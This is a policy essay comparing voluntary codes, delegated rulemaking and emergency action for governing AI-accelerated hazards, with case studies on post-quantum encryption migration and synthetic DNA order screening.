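### Marchant's case and the survey of 634 programmes

Marchant, who warned about the pacing problem in 2011, thinks it is irresponsible to wait for legislators when a technology is moving quickly. An organisation can try out a voluntary code of conduct and drop it if it doesn't work. A code can also apply in many countries at once, whereas a statute usually applies only in the country that passed it. He recalls that around 2006 some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specifically on nanotechnology,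 though general laws on chemicals and workplaces covered some of the risks.

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and compared them on more than 100 criteria. The programmes date from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards, according to Tech Monitor. Governments had set up more of them than any other type of organisation. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met.

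The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it ended before AI chatbots came into wide use. It also recorded what the programmes contained, not whether anyone followed them. Marchant concluded that soft law works better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people see it as legitimate. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) likewise describes reliance on aligned incentives as soft law's most cited weakness.

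### Later evidence on compliance

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no tests based on the commitments, using public evidence of what it had done by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

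These scores probably understate compliance, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and have good reasons to keep security measures secret. However, the scores may overstate what the commitments achieved, because the companies might have done some of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments' vague wording and the lack of any mechanism to monitor the companies.

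At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight hadn't done so, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had done what it promised.

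Signing a code may also change little. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models. Those from signatories scored an average of 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. Almost all the difference came from documents such as usage policies, which commercial sellers need anyway. Signatories were no more open about their training data or computing costs.

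The chemical industry has a longer record with voluntary rules. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its American members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that fell short, and some companies may have joined mainly to protect their reputations.

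### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Soft law worked much better for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University met in April 1974 to discuss the risks. In July it published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after the meeting.

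NIH could withdraw money from researchers who broke its guidelines, even though the guidelines were not a regulation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad without the necessary approval. He lost several grants and his post as department head. NIH could also change the guidelines without a new statute, and it began relaxing them in 1978 as scientists became less worried about the risks.

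In the invented example, AI makes the hazard feasible after 15 months and the agency's rule arrives 16.8 months later. A funder that started on the same day and took 16 months, as NIH did after Asilomar, would have its guidelines ready one month after the hazard, but they would bind only the laboratories it funded.

That limit mattered less in 1976 than it would now. Few laboratories then had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public grants, and the scientists had raised the alarm themselves. NIH didn't control companies, although many said they would follow its guidelines. A few Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up its secret biological weapons programme, which the binding Biological Weapons Convention didn't stop either.

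### How long a technical standard takes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. A committee of experts writes a draft, and national standards bodies then comment on it and vote. ISO also requires consensus, which means that no important group should still be seriously opposed on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. Each such group is therefore close to being a veto player. If the work in the invented example took three years, the standard would arrive 21 months after the hazard and about four months after the agency's binding rule.

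The European standards for the AI Act have taken even longer. The act describes in general terms what developers of high-risk AI systems must do and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't have to use these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the requirements the standards cover.

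The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline, which was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) but August 2026 according to a presentation by the standards committee in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline whichever date is correct.

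In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

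Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act has appeared so far. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had listed a quality management standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. European Parliament Research's page, updated two days later, lists the rest as still in development. The first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, about two months longer than the AI Act took from proposal to publication.

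The delay also changed the law. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for amending the act, along with delays in setting up national authorities. It was published in the Official Journal nine days before the August 2026 deadline. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, so legislators postponed the rules in less than eight months, while the standards committee was still writing most of its drafts.

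### The same disagreements in a different room

According to the committee's presentation, the work was delayed because the subject is technically difficult, many of the experts had never written a standard before, and consensus takes time. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in a May 2025 meeting, along with over 1,000 from national committees. AI could help new members with drafting, but the members would still have to reach agreement themselves.

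The law firm CMS reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that consensus was especially difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Engineers can measure how much more often a system wrongly rejects applicants from one group than from another, but they can't calculate how large a difference society should accept. Legislators left such questions open in the act, so the committee had to argue about them. The first standard to appear covers quality management within companies, which is probably easier to agree on.

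Shortening the procedure created another dispute. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, people leading work on several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the usual process. Experts could finish a standard on a new chemical sooner if they only had to agree on how to detect it. But if they had to decide which factories should pay for new equipment, companies would have as much reason to resist in a committee as in a legislature.

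### Who writes the rules and who stays outside

Companies often have the most expertise and the most money to spend on committee work, so they can shape a standard to suit themselves. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), identified 143 people who said online that they belonged to the AI standards committee. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. One expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager.

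The count may not represent the whole committee, because it includes only people who mention their membership online. But the Commission accepted that most participants come from industry and said that technical standards need industry's input. It also said that more civil society experts were involved than for other safety rules. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called in November for more openness.

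Another weakness is that nobody has to join. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered 13 AI companies, of which seven had fully signed the EU's Code of Practice, one had signed part of it and five had not signed. None of the companies based outside Europe and the United States had signed. Refusing to sign doesn't prove that a company is careless, and the AI Act still applies to its models in Europe. But if a code on dangerous pathogens were purely voluntary, the least careful laboratory could stay out, and a single escape from it could undo everyone else's precautions.

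A voluntary code can also delay a binding law. Marchant says companies have a reason to follow soft law because they want to avoid formal regulation, which might cost them more. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills on recombinant DNA. Many scientists opposed them, arguing that the NIH guidelines were enough, and none passed. The feared disasters never happened, so the lack of a statute probably did little harm. But a legislature could make the same choice about a hazard that turned out to be worse. It is hard to show how often codes cause such delays, because nobody can observe whether a law would have passed without the code.

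### Soft law that prepared the way for binding law

Sometimes a voluntary rule helps governments make a binding one faster. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how countries should warn each other about radiation crossing their borders. The Soviet Union still didn't warn its neighbours promptly when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The disaster made governments willing to agree on a treaty, and negotiators could draw on the guidelines to write it. Governments adopted the treaty that September, and it entered into force in October, six months after the accident and faster than the Paris Agreement.

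A scheme for trade in dangerous chemicals took much longer to become law. From 1989, two United Nations bodies ran a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of listed chemicals. Governments made it binding through the Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004. The voluntary scheme gave importing countries some protection during those 15 years, though critics can argue that it also made a treaty seem less urgent.

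Legislators are also adding legal duties to voluntary AI rules. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, so the Code of Practice is now backed by enforceable law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

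These cases support using soft law as a first draft, if someone is required to turn it into binding rules. For example, a legislature could pass a short statute making a code compulsory after two years unless an agency issues a better rule first. Companies would then gain little by using the code to delay regulation.

### Comparing soft law, delegation and emergency action

| | Soft law | Delegation | Emergency action |
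|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 months for the 1974 letter, 16 months for the NIH guidelines, about 3 years for an ISO standard | 3 months for the US ban on fentanyl-related drugs, 14 to 20 months for changes to treaty lists | Days for an executive order, 2 to 6 weeks for the three US crisis statutes |
| Reach | Volunteers in any country, and people who depend on a funder, buyer or insurer that requires it | Everyone under the agency or treaty, but only for hazards within the mandate | Everyone in the country, within the limits of existing powers or a new statute |
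| Enforceability | Usually weak, but strong where somebody can withdraw money or a contract | Legal penalties, if the agency has enough staff | Legal penalties at once, though a court may later strike the measure down |
| Legitimacy | Depends on who wrote it, and voters often had no say | Legislators set the limits in advance | Elected leaders decide, with little debate beforehand |

Delegation is the best of the three for a hazard that somebody might use deliberately, because it can bind unwilling people and still act within months. Unlike soft law, however, it needs an existing statute or treaty. Where there is none, funders and suppliers can set conditions while legislators write the law. Emergency action is faster still, but it usually starts after visible harm and is a poor way to settle technical details.

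The choice also depends on who could create the hazard. If only 20 laboratories have the equipment and all rely on public grants, a funding condition could protect people almost as well as a statute, and much sooner. If anyone can create the hazard with a laptop and a published method, a code for scientists will have little effect, and controls on suppliers will help only if the person still needs to buy something.

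## Assessing two hazards, encryption and synthetic DNA

AI has already produced new results on encryption, and the US government began replacing older encryption methods years before those results appeared. The danger from synthetic DNA predates the AI tools that may add to it, and American sellers still have no general legal duty to check what they sell.

### Encryption and the lattice results

Most secure internet traffic relies on RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is safe only while nobody can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve methods depend on a similarly hard problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one that big, but in 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for replacements, known as post-quantum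 cryptography. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released a program.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several results about lattices, including a new quantum algorithm for attacking the structured kind that both standards use. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", which is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. Let n be the size of each structured block in the lattice. If an attacker's work grew exponentially, as 2^(cn), doubling n would double the exponent. Quasi-polynomial work grows roughly as

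n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than people thought. But c rises with the number of blocks, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain strength by adding blocks while n stays at 256.

Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, they published their findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The group found that the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the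 smallest version of either standard. By comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

This hazard is therefore not practicable, and no governance lag has begun. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and two weeks of review is too short to tell how far the improvements will go. It still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old methods. It also recommended building systems that let engineers quickly swap methods, and asked NIST to standardise more alternatives that don't share the same mathematics.

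### The weaknesses that nobody has described

A second set of discoveries is more worrying. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some encryption now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards.

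Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from well-informed outsiders, several of whom suspect elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use even when nobody can yet carry out the attack.

In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. Soghoian points out that the assessment seems to cover only the published lattice work.

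It is hard to say when this hazard begins. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, cracking it may already be feasible, but only for the few organisations that own that much hardware.

### The reported pause

VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused it. According to Soghoian's summary, Reuters reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had already shut the research down and had proposed security clearances and a first look at findings for any future work. Two days later, the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett,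 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

An informal request is the fastest control in either case, since it needs no vote, draft or comment period. It is also the hardest to check, because the public can't see its terms and no court has reviewed it. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is probably right over several years, since the weaknesses are in the mathematics and other laboratories have capable models. A pause could still help if it kept a working attack from thieves for six months, but six months is a small part of the time governments have allowed for replacing the old encryption methods.

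### Quick review and slow replacement

| Step | Dates | Time taken or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of the lattice results | 16 to 30 November 2026 | 14 days |
| NIST's response to their publication | 30 November to 3 December 2026 | 3 days |
| Choosing and writing the first post-quantum standards | 2016 to August 2024 | About 8 years |
| Moving the most important federal systems to new key agreement | August 2024 to December 2030 | Over 6 years |
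| Moving the same systems to new signatures | August 2024 to December 2031 | Over 7 years |
| Finishing the federal migration | August 2024 to 2035 | About 11 years |

Much of the eight years of standards work went to letting cryptographers attack the candidates. The wait was worthwhile, because in 2022 researchers broke two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, using ordinary computers. AI may shorten this stage. Earlier in 2026 an Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard that had already passed two rounds of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though they had been able to study the attack privately for weeks, according to the security newsletter qtonicquantum.

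Legislation and executive orders have taken little of the time. In 2022 Congress needed about eight months to pass a law requiring federal agencies to list their vulnerable systems and plan to replace them. President Trump's order of June 2026 then set binding dates, starting with 30 days for each agency to appoint somebody to lead the work and 90 days to submit a plan (Skadden, 2026). The White House budget office had issued instructions by 25 June (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST followed in October with guidance on which systems to move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

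The engineering is the slow part. An agency has to find every program and device that uses the old methods, get new versions from its suppliers, test that they work together, and replace equipment that can't be updated. How long this takes depends partly on priority. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. But they are wealthy software companies and still haven't finished. A hospital with 15-year-old scanners can't switch as easily. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could also knock important systems offline.

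The order also leaves out most of the economy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) says the order tells federal departments to "assist and encourage" owners of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no general deadline for private companies. British and EU authorities have published target dates between 2028 and 2035, mostly as guidance.

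A late switch can expose messages sent years earlier, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have an attack. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years and a practicable attack is z years away, some secrets will leak when

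x + y > z

If a system switches encryption at the end of 2030, four years from now, files encrypted just before the switch that must stay secret for ten years are safe only if nobody has a practical attack before the end of 2040. An attacker can't forge signatures until the attack exists, which is a good reason for giving signatures the later deadline.

| Encryption | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Dates | Standards programme 2016, first standards August 2024, federal order June 2026, lattice results 30 November 2026, deadlines from the end of 2030 to 2035 |
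| Human-bound steps | Public testing of candidate methods, purchasing, and approval of each changed system |
| Cause of delay | Engineering work and low priority, with little sign of political disagreement |
| Best route | Standards from an expert agency, made binding through executive orders and purchasing rules, with a statute for critical private systems |
| Remaining lag | None yet for lattices. For the older methods, federal agencies already have a binding rule but have four to nine years left to comply. Most private companies have no binding rule |

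### Synthetic DNA before AI design

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Screening an order means comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. The need for screening became obvious in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from DNA they had ordered. That is a reasonable date for when the hazard became practical, at least for a skilled laboratory.

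Making a virus as a weapon was already illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention and US criminal law, but no rule required sellers to check their orders. Companies acted before the government did. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. Its members estimate that they have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

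The first attempt at compulsion came in April 2024, when the White House science office issued a framework requiring researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screened. It relied on the suppliers' own declarations. The requirement was due to start in spring 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

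The replacement is stricter. Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, come under similar controls. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. These rules improve on self-declaration, but they will arrive about two and a half years after the 2024 requirement was due to start.

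Like NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the policy works through grants, so it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or the companies that serve only them. NTI adds that a responsible supplier may lose business to one that skips the checks. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would address the gap. Neither has become law, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

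Europe hasn't moved much faster. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed screening duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and at the EU's average pace of 20 months, the Parliament and the Council would sign the act in about August 2027. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted to sell in the United States.

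### AI-designed sequences and the repair of screening software

The gap in the law is much older than AI design of whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced the first working genomes designed by an AI model. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and 16 of the designs worked. The result was impressive, but it involved a simple, well-studied virus and is weak evidence about how soon AI could design a human pathogen, which would have to get past an immune system and spread between people.

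AI has already made screening harder. In October 2023 a team at Microsoft began testing whether screening software would recognise AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins, and found that it missed some. The team told the software's makers and US officials privately before publishing. The makers improved their programs within about ten months, and by the time the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team worked entirely on computers, so the study didn't show that any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful.

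A few engineers and scientists therefore repaired the software in about half the time officials took to replace a policy document. But the repair protects people only where suppliers install it. A supplier can lawfully keep using an old program, or none at all, until the federal policy takes full effect, and after that it can still do so for customers without federal grants. The new policy should make later repairs more reliable because NIST will keep testing the software.

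### Why the DNA rule waited

Drafting explains very little of the 24-year delay, and an AI that could write a perfect bill instantly would have shortened it by only a few months. The industry had a detailed procedure in 2009, the government had guidance in 2010, and Congress has had bills on the subject since at least 2023.

Political disagreement is a better explanation, but still a doubtful one. Hopkins says compulsory screening has a rare combination of support from both parties and the industry, and NTI notes that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Companies that already pay for screening benefit if their competitors have to pay too. A change of president interrupted the 2024 framework, but the new administration adopted a stricter version of the same idea. Strong opposition to screening itself would probably have weakened the replacement.

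Lack of priority fits the dates best. Nobody is known to have used ordered DNA in an attack, so no disaster has made the bills urgent, and officials missed a presidential deadline by 15 months without any public dispute over the text. Technical questions, such as how NIST should test the software, or a shortage of staff may have caused some of that delay. There may also be opponents who haven't had to state their opposition publicly, because neither chamber has voted on a bill covering all suppliers. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock and the limits of agencies' legal powers among the remaining problems.

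The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that US biosecurity tools have not kept pace with technology. This is only partly true for DNA orders. Screening software has existed for most of the period, and its makers updated it when AI exposed a weakness, but Congress never required anyone to use it.

A short statute that delegated the details would be the best remedy. NTI wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules for all suppliers within a year and review them every two years, while NIST tests the software. Even with such a law, coverage might stay incomplete for some time. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

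| Synthetic DNA | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Dates | Synthetic poliovirus 2002, industry procedure 2009, US guidance 2010, framework April 2024, order to replace it May 2025, new policy November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| Human-bound steps | Votes in Congress, rulemaking by the Commerce Department, EU negotiations |
| Cause of delay | Mainly lack of priority, with a smaller part for the change of president and possibly some hidden opposition |
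| Best route | A statute covering every supplier that delegates the technical rules, with the funding condition in the meantime |
| Remaining lag | About 25 years for federally funded buyers when the policy takes full effect. For other US buyers, 24 years so far and still growing |

### The two cases under other research speeds

Faster research didn't cause either delay. Governments had decades of warning about both hazards, from Shor's algorithm in 1994 and the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, but they used it differently. Work on new encryption began before anyone could break the old kind, probably because NIST and the NSA were already responsible for protecting the government's own secrets. No American agency had equivalent responsibility for the synthetic DNA that private companies sold to private laboratories.

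The future pace of research affects the two hazards differently. Suppose an attack on the older encryption, or an AI tool that makes ordered DNA much more dangerous, becomes practical at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2033. Suppose also that Congress passes a DNA statute in mid-2027. The Commerce Department might finish its rules within one year, as NTI proposes, or take 2.4 years, the US average for economically significant rules. The table shows how long people would be exposed in each case, assuming agencies and suppliers comply on time.

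| Practicable at the end of | Most important federal systems, key agreement | Last federal systems to switch | DNA orders, rules in mid-2028 | DNA orders, rules in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 years | 8 years | 6 months | Nearly 2 years |
| 2029 | 1 year | 6 years | None | None |
| 2033 | None | 2 years | None | None |

The encryption assessment depends on the date of the attack. The present deadlines would be adequate for the most important systems if an attack came in 2033, except for recorded messages that need to stay secret. If it came in 2027, the deadlines would be badly late, and officials would have to accept some of the breakdowns that a rushed switch brings. Recent research points towards the earlier dates. Experts used to think that breaking a common form of RSA would take tens of millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and Physics World reports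 that the lowest estimate is now 10,000. The number has fallen at least a thousandfold in a few years. However, the estimates assume different kinds of machine, and nobody has yet built one that could do this. If the undisclosed weaknesses need only ordinary computers, an attack could come even sooner.

For DNA, Congress's decision matters more than the speed of research. If Congress passes a statute in 2027, only very fast progress would leave a new gap, which would be short. If it passes nothing, privately funded orders remain outside the rules however fast research moves. Slow progress in AI biology wouldn't remove the original problem, because a skilled laboratory could already make poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002 without AI.
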